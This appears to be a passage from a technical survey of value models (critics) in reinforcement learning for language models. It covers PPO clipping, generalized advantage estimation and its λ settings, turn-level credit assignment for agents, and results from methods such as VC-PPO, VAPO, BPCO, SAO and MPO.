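A critic estimates V at every token, and the policy trains on advantages computed from those estimates. With a perfect critic, a token's advantage would be the change in V when the policy adds that token. Real critics make errors and the final reward is noisy, so developers combine the critic's estimates with the final reward, usually with generalized advantage estimation (GAE).

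### From advantages to an update

The basic update moves the policy's weights in the direction

E[ A · ∇ log π(y | s) ]

where the average runs over the tokens in a batch of responses, A is the advantage of token y, and ∇ log π(y | s) is the direction that makes y more likely after prefix s. This formula is only valid for responses that the current policy wrote. Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so developers want to make several updates from each batch, but after the first update the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses, and repeated updates can ruin it.

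PPO limits this damage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track how far each token's probability has moved since the policy generated the batch:

ρ = π_new(y | s) / π_old(y | s)

The policy then maximizes

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage improves the objective until its probability reaches 0.12, and any further increase gains nothing. With a negative advantage, the gain stops at 0.08. Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided. If other updates have pushed a good token from 0.10 down to 0.05, the objective still pulls it back up.

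This objective averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without any limit, the average was −0.39.

A limit on the ratio is much stricter for unlikely tokens. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012, but from 0.9 it can rise to 1. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO; Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) therefore uses a variant that limits the change in the probability itself to ε.

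How developers average the loss also affects each token's credit. Many implementations average over the tokens in each response first and then over responses, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts for a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token response. *VAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance, averages over all the tokens in the batch, which gives every token equal weight.

GRPO uses the same clipped objective as PPO. The two methods differ in how they calculate A.

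### Residuals and GAE

GAE starts from the temporal-difference residual, which compares the critic's estimates before and after a step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is any reward at that step and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Work on language models usually sets γ to 1, and there is no reward before the end, so the residual before the last step is the change in the critic's estimate. At the last step, it is the final reward minus the last estimate.

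Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up the residuals from the current step onwards, giving later ones less weight:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

(This is the formula for γ = 1.) A program computes it backwards from the last step, since Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁.

Suppose a four-step response ends in a wrong answer and receives a final reward of 0. The critic's estimates before the four steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, respectively.

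| Step | Estimate before the step | Residual (advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.43 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.30 | −0.3 |

The second step, where the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.2, gets the most blame at every λ. At λ = 1 the intermediate estimates cancel, so each step's advantage is the final reward minus the estimate before that step. The third step gets −0.2, even though it raised the estimated chance of success. At λ = 0.5 it gets almost no blame, and at λ = 0 it gets credit.

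GRPO would give all four steps the same credit. If half the group's responses were correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards would both be 0.5, so each step would get −1. The two steps that raised the response's chance of being correct would lose as much probability as the step that lowered it.

GAE also averages predictions over different distances. For the first step, the critic's later estimates differ from its starting estimate by 0.1 after one step, −0.3 after two and −0.2 after three, and the final reward differs from it by −0.5. At λ = 0.5, these four differences have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, which gives an average of −0.11. Bootstrapped labels for training a critic use the same weights, so a GAE advantage equals the bootstrapped label minus the critic's current estimate.

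### Less noise, but sometimes the wrong direction

The advantage R − V(s) uses the critic's estimate, V(s), as a baseline. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged because, like a privileged critic's estimate, it doesn't depend on the next token. It can also greatly reduce the noise in the updates.

Suppose the next token is either x or y, with equal probability. The policy succeeds 90% of the time after x and 70% of the time after y, so V before the choice is 0.8. The policy has one adjustable weight, the log-odds of choosing x, so the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 if it picks x and −0.5 if it picks y. The table shows the update from a single rollout under four signals.

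| Signal | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward R | 0.05 | 0.198 |
| R minus a baseline of 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.038 |
| Change in V, exact critic | 0.05 | 0 |
| Change in V, critic estimates 0.95 after y | −0.0125 | 0.004 |

With the raw reward, every success makes the chosen token more likely, even when the policy chose the worse token, y, so the preference for x emerges only over many rollouts. With the baseline, a success counts for 0.2 and a failure for −0.8. The variance falls to about a fifth, so the same precision takes about a fifth as many rollouts. Even a poor baseline doesn't change the average. A baseline of 0.3 would still give 0.05, with a variance of 0.10.

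Using the exact change in V removes the noise, because the update no longer depends on how the rest of the rollout went. But if the critic overrates y, the average update is negative and training favours the worse token. More rollouts would only make that wrong result more precise. Schulman and colleagues warned in 2015 that an algorithm with a biased gradient can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

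Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the exact size of the bias. If eₜ is the critic's error at step t, the GAE advantage is wrong on average by

−eₜ + (1 − λ) · E[ eₜ₊₁ + λeₜ₊₂ + λ²eₜ₊₃ + … ]

where the sum stops at the last estimate before the end. The first term is harmless because it is part of the baseline. The second is harmful when the size of the later errors depends on which token the policy picks, as it does for y in the example. At λ = 1 this term disappears, and the bias with it. A discount factor below 1, by contrast, adds bias even with a perfect critic.

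The choice of λ therefore trades noise against bias. Wei and colleagues write the expected squared error of a batch's gradient as bias² + variance/N, where N is the number of rollouts. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the bias, so the best λ can change with batch size.

### Making λ depend on length

A fixed λ below 1 has very different effects in short and long responses. At λ = 0.99, the final residual has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, in the advantage of a token 1,000 positions earlier. That advantage depends almost entirely on how the critic's estimates change over the next few hundred tokens. If a token introduces an error into a solution but the critic's estimate only drops 3,000 tokens later, that token gets almost no blame.

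*VAPO* makes λ depend on the length of the response, L. Over a long response, the weights in the GAE sum add up to about

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

which is a rough measure of how many later tokens affect an advantage. It is 20 at λ = 0.95 and 100 at λ = 0.99. Setting it equal to a fixed multiple of the length, αL, gives

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The final residual has its smallest weight in the first token's advantage, where it is

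(1 − 1/(αL))ᴸ⁻¹ ≈ exp(−1/α)

This limit doesn't depend on L. With α = 0.5 it is about 0.135:

| Response length | Weight at the first token, λ fixed at 0.99 | Length-adaptive λ, α = 0.5 | Weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.135 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.00004 | 0.998 | 0.135 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.9998 | 0.135 |

Developers now choose α instead of λ, and the choice still matters a lot. At α = 0.1, the minimum weight on the final reward is 0.000045, which is nearly pure bootstrapping. Qi and colleagues settled on α = 0.4, which gives a minimum of about 0.08. The agent-training method SAO, from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses α = 1.5, which gives the final reward at least half the weight at every token.

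In theory, the formula can slightly bias the advantage even if the critic is perfect, because it makes λ depend on the length of the response. Length depends on what the policy writes, and often on whether it is succeeding, so the weights in the GAE sum are no longer independent of the outcome.

### One λ for the critic and another for the policy

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) proposed decoupled GAE as part of its remedy for PPO's failures on long reasoning. Decoupled GAE trains the critic with λ = 1 but computes the policy's advantages with a lower λ, which was 0.95 in that paper. VAPO, BPCO and SAO all kept λ = 1 for the critic.

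The older default of 0.95 for both comes from robot simulations and video games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and their total varies widely. A language model usually gets one bounded reward at the end, so Yuan and colleagues saw less reason to reduce the variance of the critic's labels.

For the policy, a lower λ can still speed up learning. Suppose, for simplicity, that all residuals have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The variance of an advantage is then proportional to

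1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …

At λ = 0.95 this sum is about 10. At λ = 1 it equals the number of tokens left, so the variance at the start of a 10,000-token response is about a thousand times as large as at λ = 0.95.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy can use a critic trained with a different λ from its own without adding bias to its gradient. The critic's error at the current token adds no bias, but its errors at later tokens still do, however it was trained. Decoupling the two λs helps because it makes the critic more accurate, which reduces this bias.

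### Agents and tool output

An agent writes a command, a program runs it, and the output becomes part of the prefix for the agent's next turn. The policy didn't choose the tokens in the output, so training doesn't adjust their probabilities, but they still affect V. If the agent runs a test and it fails, the chance of success might drop from 0.6 to 0.2 before the agent writes another word.

If GAE counted every token of output as a step, a long output would cut off credit to everything before it. At λ = 0.99, 2,000 tokens of output would multiply that credit by about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Hou and colleagues instead connect the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

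δ = r + γV(first token of next action) − V(last token of this action)

A(last token of this action) = δ + γλ · A(first token of next action)

The whole output then counts as one step, and the critic's estimates inside it have no effect. This filters out only part of the environment's randomness, though Hou and colleagues say that it filters the randomness out. The estimate at the start of the next action already reflects what the tool returned, so the residual still includes the drop from 0.6 to 0.2 after the failed test, which the agent needs in order to learn from test results.

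*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats each turn as a single action. It uses the critic's estimate at the last token before the agent begins to write. The residual is the change in this estimate from the start of one turn to the start of the next, and every token in a turn gets the same advantage. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that token-level critics learn poorly in this setting because most steps add a single token while some add a whole block of tool output.

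A rollout has far fewer turns than tokens, so a turn-level method can set λ and γ below 1 without shrinking the final reward's weight to almost nothing. Li and colleagues found that λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 worked best. With those settings, the final residual in a ten-turn rollout has a weight of about 0.35 at the first turn. Their token-level version had to keep both at 1 because even a slight reduction made training diverge.

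The experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a suitable product, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table shows average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
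| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, or its KL penalty, didn't prevent the crash in WebShop. Using more questions with fewer rollouts each only delayed it. A critic clearly made training more stable, but it is less certain that turn-level values work better than token-level ones. Turn-PPO also used a lower λ and clipped whole turns at once, and the token-level version did not have a length-adaptive λ, so any of these could explain the gains in Sokoban.

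Hou and colleagues found the opposite on maths problems that the model solved using Python. After 400 training steps, the model trained with token-level values scored 89.8% on AIME 2025. The score was 87.3% with one value per turn, read at the turn's last token, and 85.8% with the values averaged over each turn. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the scores were 66.8%, 62.8% and 60.5%.

However, Hou and colleagues estimate each turn's value at its last token, while Turn-PPO estimates it before the agent makes its choices in that turn. By the last token, the critic's input includes nearly everything the agent wrote in the turn, so the baseline already includes most of the effect of the choices it should help to judge. The result is therefore good evidence against the versions that Hou and colleagues tried, but weaker evidence against Turn-PPO.

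### Multiscale Policy Optimization

Ren and colleagues developed Multiscale Policy Optimization (MPO), which combines credit for turns with credit for tokens. They examined a critic's estimates in 2,048 rollouts of a search agent. In the median rollout, 89.5% of the variance in the estimates came from differences between the averages of whole turns. But the boundaries between turns, where a tool responds, accounted for just 9.2% of the total squared change from one token to the next. The rest built up in small movements within turns.

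MPO first runs GAE over turns, using only the estimates at the start of each turn, with λ = 0.8. It then runs a separate GAE over the tokens inside each turn, with λ = 0.95, and combines the two:

A(token) = A(turn) + β · [ A(local) − average of A(local) over the turn ]

With the standard setting β = 1, the local part moves credit between tokens within a turn without changing the turn's average. Suppose the four steps in the earlier example were two turns of two tokens each. The turn advantages would be −0.46 and −0.20, and the four tokens would get −0.40, −0.52, −0.14 and −0.26, so the second token would again get the most blame.

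MPO also replaces PPO's per-token ratio with a whole-turn ratio, the product of the token ratios. Each token's advantage still acts only on that token's own probability, because the local corrections add up to zero and would cancel if they all acted on the same ratio. Whole-turn ratios reach the clipping limits quickly. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the turn's ratio is about 2.7. Li and colleagues also saw much more clipping in Turn-PPO than in token-level PPO, and considered this a reason the method is stable.

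Ren and colleagues show with an example why value estimates inside a turn are risky. The first token of a four-token turn decides between an option with an expected reward of 0.55 and one with 0.45. The critic's estimate is correct at the start of the turn, but later in the turn the critic values the better option at 0.35 and the worse one at 0.65. Token-level GAE at λ = 0.8 then gives the better option an advantage of −0.05, so training favours the worse one. Turn-level GAE doesn't use the estimates inside the turn and correctly gives the better option +0.05.

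But the local part of the full MPO formula does use those estimates. With the standard settings, the formula gives the better option a credit of about −0.08, which is a worse result than token-level GAE's. Part of the problem is that the average MPO subtracts depends on the tokens the agent wrote, so it isn't a valid baseline. The example supports turn-level credit alone, not the combination that Ren and colleagues recommend.

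Their experiments nevertheless favour the combination. The table shows the percentage of questions on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, that a 4-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model each answered correctly at the first attempt.

| Method | Where advantages differ | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Between responses only | 39.3 | 41.8 |
| PPO | Between tokens | 40.9 | 45.2 |
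| VAPO | Between tokens | 43.2 | 46.7 |
| SAO | Between tokens | 43.8 | 45.4 |
| MPO with β = 0 | Between turns | 41.8 | Not tested |
| MPO | Between turns and tokens | 48.1 | 50.3 |

Turn-level credit alone (β = 0) beat ordinary PPO by about one point but did worse than VAPO and SAO, which assign credit to tokens. Adding the local part raised the score by more than six points. Doubling its strength reduced the score to 45.1, and using token ratios instead of whole-turn ratios reduced it to 45.7. MPO had the best score on all nine measures at both model sizes, though with the larger model it led the next-best method by only 0.12 points on one set of expert-level questions.

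Each result comes from a single training run, and Ren and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. Raising the turn-level λ from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the score by 1.7 points, while lowering it to 0.60 reduced the score by only 0.6. That pattern could easily be noise, so a difference of one or two points between settings means little. The six-point gain from adding token-level credit is harder to explain as noise, and it suggests that the critic's estimates inside a turn were accurate enough to help more often than they hurt.

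## Keeping the value model stable in long reasoning and agent training

Early attempts to train long reasoning with PPO often made the model worse, with answers getting shorter and scores falling soon after training began. Since early 2025, researchers have traced such failures to specific faults and found fixes for them. Most of these faults are in how the critic learns or how its estimates are used to update the policy.

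### A critic that made answers shorter

In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths. The model scored 5.6% on recent AIME problems when trained with ordinary PPO and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 35.8% when trained with GRPO.

The PPO critic started as a copy of a reward model, which was common practice at the time. But a reward model only learns to score finished responses. It tends to give an unfinished response a low score because so much is missing, and the score climbs as the response nears its end. When such a model serves as the critic, GAE credits the latest token for each rise.

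Suppose the value estimate rises by 0.001 per token regardless of what the policy writes. At λ = 0.95, a token far from the end gets a false advantage of about 0.02, because GAE sums roughly the next twenty rises. A token near the end gets less because fewer rises follow it. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their own runs, where the earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages. They concluded that training favoured early tokens over later ones, and that this made the model stop writing the long reasoning it needed. The grader probably did not cause this, since it scored only the final answer.

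The critic's labels also used λ = 0.95. For tokens far from the end of a response, the labels therefore depended mostly on the critic's own wrong estimates, so training did little to correct those estimates.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes in a method they called VC-PPO. Before the policy began to learn, they pretrained the critic on responses from a fixed policy, using the final rewards as labels. They then used decoupled GAE, with λ = 1 for the critic's labels and a lower λ for the policy. Answers no longer collapsed, and the AIME score rose to 41.9%. With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. The gain was confined to maths. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 49.4%, and on Codeforces programming problems their scores were within 0.2 points of each other.

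The AIME score also depended on the policy's λ. It was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The paper gives the same 29.4% for a version without separate λs, and that version's GPQA score matches the λ = 1 run too. They were probably the same run, with λ = 1 for both critic and policy. If so, the comparison shows that the policy benefits from a λ below 1, but it doesn't test what happens when a pretrained critic is trained on bootstrapped labels again.

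### VAPO's repairs and their overlap

A month later, another ByteDance team tested that case in *VAPO*, which started from the same base model and added five changes to the two in VC-PPO. The team then removed the changes one at a time. The scores are for AIME 2024.

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λs | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
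| VAPO without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO with one response per prompt instead of 16 | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Without value pretraining, the model collapsed as it had under ordinary PPO. Removing the separate λs lowered the score by 27 points, which is much better evidence for unbiased critic labels than the VC-PPO test. The drops from removing each repair individually add up to 123 points, but the full method scored only 55 points higher than PPO. The effects of the repairs therefore depend on each other, and the table can't show how much each one contributes alone.

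VAPO scored 60% to 61% in all three runs, and none of them crashed. DAPO, a critic-free relative of GRPO, had scored 50% starting from the same base model, and VAPO reached that score in 60% as many steps. VAPO's score was a record for that base model in April 2025, though newer models score far higher.

VAPO relied unusually heavily on its critic. It set α, the parameter that ties λ to response length, to 0.05, so the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is only about exp(−20), or two billionths. In a 10,000-token response, each advantage depends mainly on how the critic's estimates change over the next 500 tokens or so. This helps explain why an untrained critic was so damaging. VAPO still sampled 16 responses per prompt, as a group method would.

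### Plain PPO with λ = 1

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (March 2025) got good results without any of these repairs, using ordinary PPO with λ = 1, rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. It scored higher on AIME 2024, MATH500 and the hardest part of GPQA than a DeepSeek run in the style of R1-Zero that started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, and it needed a tenth as many training steps.

This can be reconciled with the VC-PPO diagnosis, because setting λ to 1 removes both faults that Yuan and colleagues found. The critic's later estimates cancel, so a steady climb in those estimates can't bias the update, and the final reward keeps its full weight.

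It also removes most of the benefit of having a critic. The critic supplies only a baseline, and the credit each token receives still depends on chance in everything generated after it. *VAPO* notes that Open-Reasoner-Zero only matched critic-free methods such as GRPO and DAPO, which is about what we would expect when the critic is used only as a baseline. It is harder to lower λ, and so use the critic's estimates for individual tokens, without letting the critic's errors dominate.

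### A small test that should be easy to pass

By August 2026 the ByteDance repairs were well known, but critics still often failed. Qi and colleagues designed a test to tell whether a failure came from the training method or from problems that were too hard. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on only 1,460 maths problems, all of which it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on such a small set. If it doesn't, the optimization is probably at fault, because the model is capable enough and has plenty of successes to learn from.

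Each run lasted 1,500 iterations with 1,024 responses per iteration, or more than 1,000 attempts per problem. That much repetition can cause overfitting, so the researchers also tracked the model's score on AIME 2025, which wasn't in the training set. They then changed the method step by step, which resulted in a recipe called BPCO.

Qi and colleagues began with PPO at λ = 1, but the training reward rose and then collapsed. Training became stable when they replaced PPO's limit on probability ratios with a limit on the change in the probability itself.

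The collapse happened at λ = 1, the setting that had worked for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The models and data were different, and a thousand passes over the same problems may have given a weakness in PPO's clipping more time to take effect. Whatever the cause, λ = 1 protects the policy from bias in the critic but doesn't prevent every kind of instability.

Next, the researchers lowered λ to 0.99 so that errors in the critic would reach the policy. Training became unstable again, and they kept this setting as a stress test for the following changes.

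One cause was the critic's output layer, which could produce any number even though the reward was always 0 or 1. Some estimates fell far outside that range. If an estimate jumps from 0.8 to 3, the token appears to have an advantage of 2.2, when no token can change the chance of success by more than 1. The repair passes the raw output z through a function that can't leave the range:

V = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π

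A raw output of 0 becomes 0.5, an output of 1 becomes 0.75, and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. For other reward ranges, developers scale and shift the formula. Wang and colleagues' value model never had this problem because its estimate is already a probability. With bounded estimates, the training reward could approach 100% at λ = 0.99.

### The explained-variance trap

The critic's labels still used λ = 0.99, which made explained variance misleading. Explained variance against those labels quickly approached 1, which would normally indicate an excellent critic, but the policy's training remained unstable.

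The labels were easy to predict because, far from the end of a response, they consisted almost entirely of the critic's own estimates for later prefixes, made before its latest update. The critic can match such labels by staying consistent with its earlier estimates, even if those estimates are unrelated to success.

For example, suppose a critic gives every prefix 0.9 on half of the problems and 0.1 on the other half, but the policy succeeds half the time on every problem. Far from the end of a response, the bootstrapped labels are almost exactly 0.9 and 0.1. The critic matches them, so its explained variance against these labels is close to 1. The final rewards have a variance of 0.25, and the critic's errors against them have a variance of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Its explained variance against the final rewards is therefore 1 − 0.41/0.25 = −0.64, which is worse than always predicting 0.5.

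Qi and colleagues switched to λ = 1 for the critic's labels, as Yuan and colleagues had, and left the policy's λ at 0.99. Training became faster and more stable. Explained variance fell to a believable level because it now compared the critic's estimates with labels that weren't computed from those estimates. Developers who bootstrap their labels for other reasons can avoid a misleadingly high explained variance by calculating it against the final reward.

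### Raw advantages, reference answers and response length

Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps updates at a steady size, but they should shrink as the policy improves. Once the model solves nearly every problem, there is little left to correct and most of the remaining variation in the advantages is noise.

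Suppose the advantages in a late batch have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Rescaling then turns a token's advantage of +0.01 into (0.01 − 0.02)/0.05 = −0.2, which is twenty times as large in magnitude and has the opposite sign, so training discourages a token that helped slightly. When Qi and colleagues stopped rescaling, the training reward was about the same but the model kept more of its AIME score, which suggests that the oversized updates had been causing overfitting.

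The researchers then gave the critic the reference answer. The training reward and AIME score both rose faster, and explained variance improved, but the AIME score peaked earlier and then declined. With so few problems, a better critic seems to have helped the policy overfit sooner. They therefore left the reference answer out of the last step and treat it as an optional part of the recipe.

The last change was to the policy's λ. With λ fixed at 0.99, the model learned the training problems fastest, but its AIME score dropped sharply after an early peak. With λ = 1, the score did not drop this way, but the model learned more slowly. With a length-adaptive λ (α = 0.4), the model learned faster than with λ = 1, and its AIME score fell less than with 0.99.

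Qi and colleagues also ran larger experiments, because a test built to expose instability can't show that the same repairs help in normal training. They compared BPCO with a critic-based method that already had unbiased labels, length-adaptive λ and the new clipping. BPCO differed from it only in bounding the estimates and leaving the advantages unscaled. They also compared BPCO with a version of GRPO that sampled 16 responses per prompt, while the critic methods sampled one response to each of 16 times as many prompts.

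On about 40,000 maths problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with BPCO than with either alternative. Removing the bound slowed learning and lowered the AIME score. Rescaling the advantages did only modest harm, probably because the model was still far from solving all the problems. The reference answer now helped on AIME as well, and so did full official solutions, even though only 7,300 of the problems had one.

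With Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, the older critic method stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps. BPCO kept improving and beat the GRPO variant. When training started from the base version of the same model, BPCO and the GRPO variant did about equally well.

In another experiment, a language model graded open-ended answers against a list of criteria. Giving the critic those criteria raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy. A more accurate critic therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, even when developers measure its accuracy correctly.

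### One rollout per prompt for agents

Agent training adds a timing problem because some attempts at a task can take far longer than others. If every update waits for a full batch, much of the hardware sits idle until the slowest attempts finish. Asynchronous training avoids this by using finished rollouts while others are still running. GRPO is poorly suited to asynchronous training because it needs the average reward of a whole group, so a rollout that finishes early has to wait for the slowest one in its group. By then the policy may have changed several times.

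A critic removes the need to generate a group of rollouts for each prompt. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua University used a critic this way in Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), which generates one rollout per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete.

SAO also changes the clipping, because the policy can be updated several times during one long rollout. The system stores each token's probability when the model writes it and later compares it with the token's probability under the current policy. If the ratio of the current probability to the stored one is outside a set range (0.7 to 6 in the maths experiments), the token has no effect on the update. PPO's one-sided clipping would still use some of these tokens.

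Hou and colleagues considered an inaccurate critic the main source of instability when each prompt has only one rollout. After large-scale value pretraining, they updated the critic twice for every policy update so that it could keep up with the changing policy. They noticed that the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mainly in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. They froze the critic's attention layers and trained its mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks. They skipped tool output when computing GAE and used a length-adaptive λ with α = 1.5.

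The maths experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B with Python, after fine-tuning the model on examples of tool use. All versions trained on 128 rollouts per batch. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME 2025, the harder BeyondAIME, the November 2025 HMMT competition, and IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
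| Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO with ordinary clipping | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

GRPO with ordinary clipping collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores come from just before the collapse. The new clipping alone raised GRPO's score by 9.3 points on AIME and 16 on BeyondAIME. Replacing the groups with a critic added about four more points on each of the four tests. Most of SAO's lead over standard GRPO therefore comes from the clipping rather than the value function, and the fairer comparison is with GRPO using the same clipping. SAO and that version of GRPO performed about equally for the first 400 steps, then SAO pulled ahead.

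On SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems, the untrained model solved 23.0%, GRPO with the new clipping solved 27.0%, and SAO solved 29.8%, or 14 more problems than GRPO.

Even this comparison changes more than the critic, because a batch of 128 rollouts covers 128 different problems in SAO but only 16 in GRPO. The greater variety could itself help. VAPO, by contrast, gained five points from using fewer prompts with more responses each, but it didn't train asynchronously.

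Hou and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of SAO:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All the critic's layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO with ordinary clipping | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of the prompt's last eight rewards in place of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The last version also used one rollout per prompt and ended up close to where the fine-tuned model had started, so varied problems are not enough without a good baseline. Updating the critic twice helped on both tests and gave higher explained variance after about 400 steps, which is when SAO overtook GRPO.

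The evidence for freezing attention is less consistent. Freezing raised the score by 6.7 points on AIME, or two of the 30 problems, but by only 0.3 on BeyondAIME. It also kept the critic's gradients smaller and smoother. VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps in this asynchronous setting, although it had been very stable in its developers' experiments.

Hou and colleagues also tested changing the goal during training. The model wrote short texts, and a judge model rewarded first a cute style, then the melodramatic style known in Japanese as chuunibyou, and finally a classical style. After each change, SAO recovered faster than a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline, because that average still reflected the old preference. This was a controlled simulation with artificial preferences, but it shows that a critic can be useful when each situation comes up only once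 and no group of attempts is available.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Hou and colleagues state that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, also used SAO in the agent training of a much larger model, GLM-5.2. This open model has 750 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. Two of SAO's developers worked on it as interns at Z.ai.

Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it switched to PPO with a critic because GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team had to divide attempts into pieces. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for responses to the same prompt, but pieces from different attempts begin with different histories, so their average reward isn't a meaningful baseline. A critic can estimate a value for each piece from its own history.

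Z.ai kept the method for its next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes the model's training as a scaled-up version of the GLM-5.2 recipe, with SAO, more varied environments and long attempts split into compacted segments. SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai built the training system on SAO and the open-source tool slime.

This is good evidence that a critic can work at the scale of a leading open model. It doesn't show how much the critic contributed, because Hou and colleagues don't compare GLM-5.2 with and without it. Z.ai also made the change partly for a practical reason, since long attempts had become hard to group.

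### A reproduction without the pretrained critic

Other developers can't repeat SAO exactly because its pretrained value model isn't public. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the rest of the method at the Chinese company JD.com. Its critic began as a copy of the policy and trained for only ten steps before the policy started to learn. It used the same frozen attention layers, double updates, clipping and length-adaptive λ as SAO.

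They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on two versions of the same maths problems. In one, the model wrote a single text solution, and in the other it could run Python over several turns. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. Bai and colleagues developed Li²SAO, a modified method, after seeing the reproduction's results.

| Method | Text only, step 100 | Text only, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
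|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| SAO reproduction | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

The reproduction started far behind GRPO on both tasks. By the end, it was 1.7 points behind on text-only reasoning and 1.4 points ahead on reasoning with Python. Bai and colleagues think the critic helps more with tools because it can distinguish a good plan from a later bad tool call, while a single solution has less structure for it to use.

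They blame the slow start on the untrained critic. When the policy began to learn, the critic's explained variance was about −3 for text-only reasoning and −5 for tool use. A value of −3 means the variance of the critic's errors is four times that of the rewards. Explained variance reached zero by about step 30 for text-only reasoning and step 36 for tool use.

This fits the training curves with tools well, since the reproduction started behind and caught up as the critic improved. It fits text-only reasoning less well, because the reproduction fell behind after about step 50, when the critic was already better than a constant guess. A critic can beat a constant guess and still assign credit poorly to individual tokens, which may explain the gap, but the different clipping in the GRPO runs could also have contributed.

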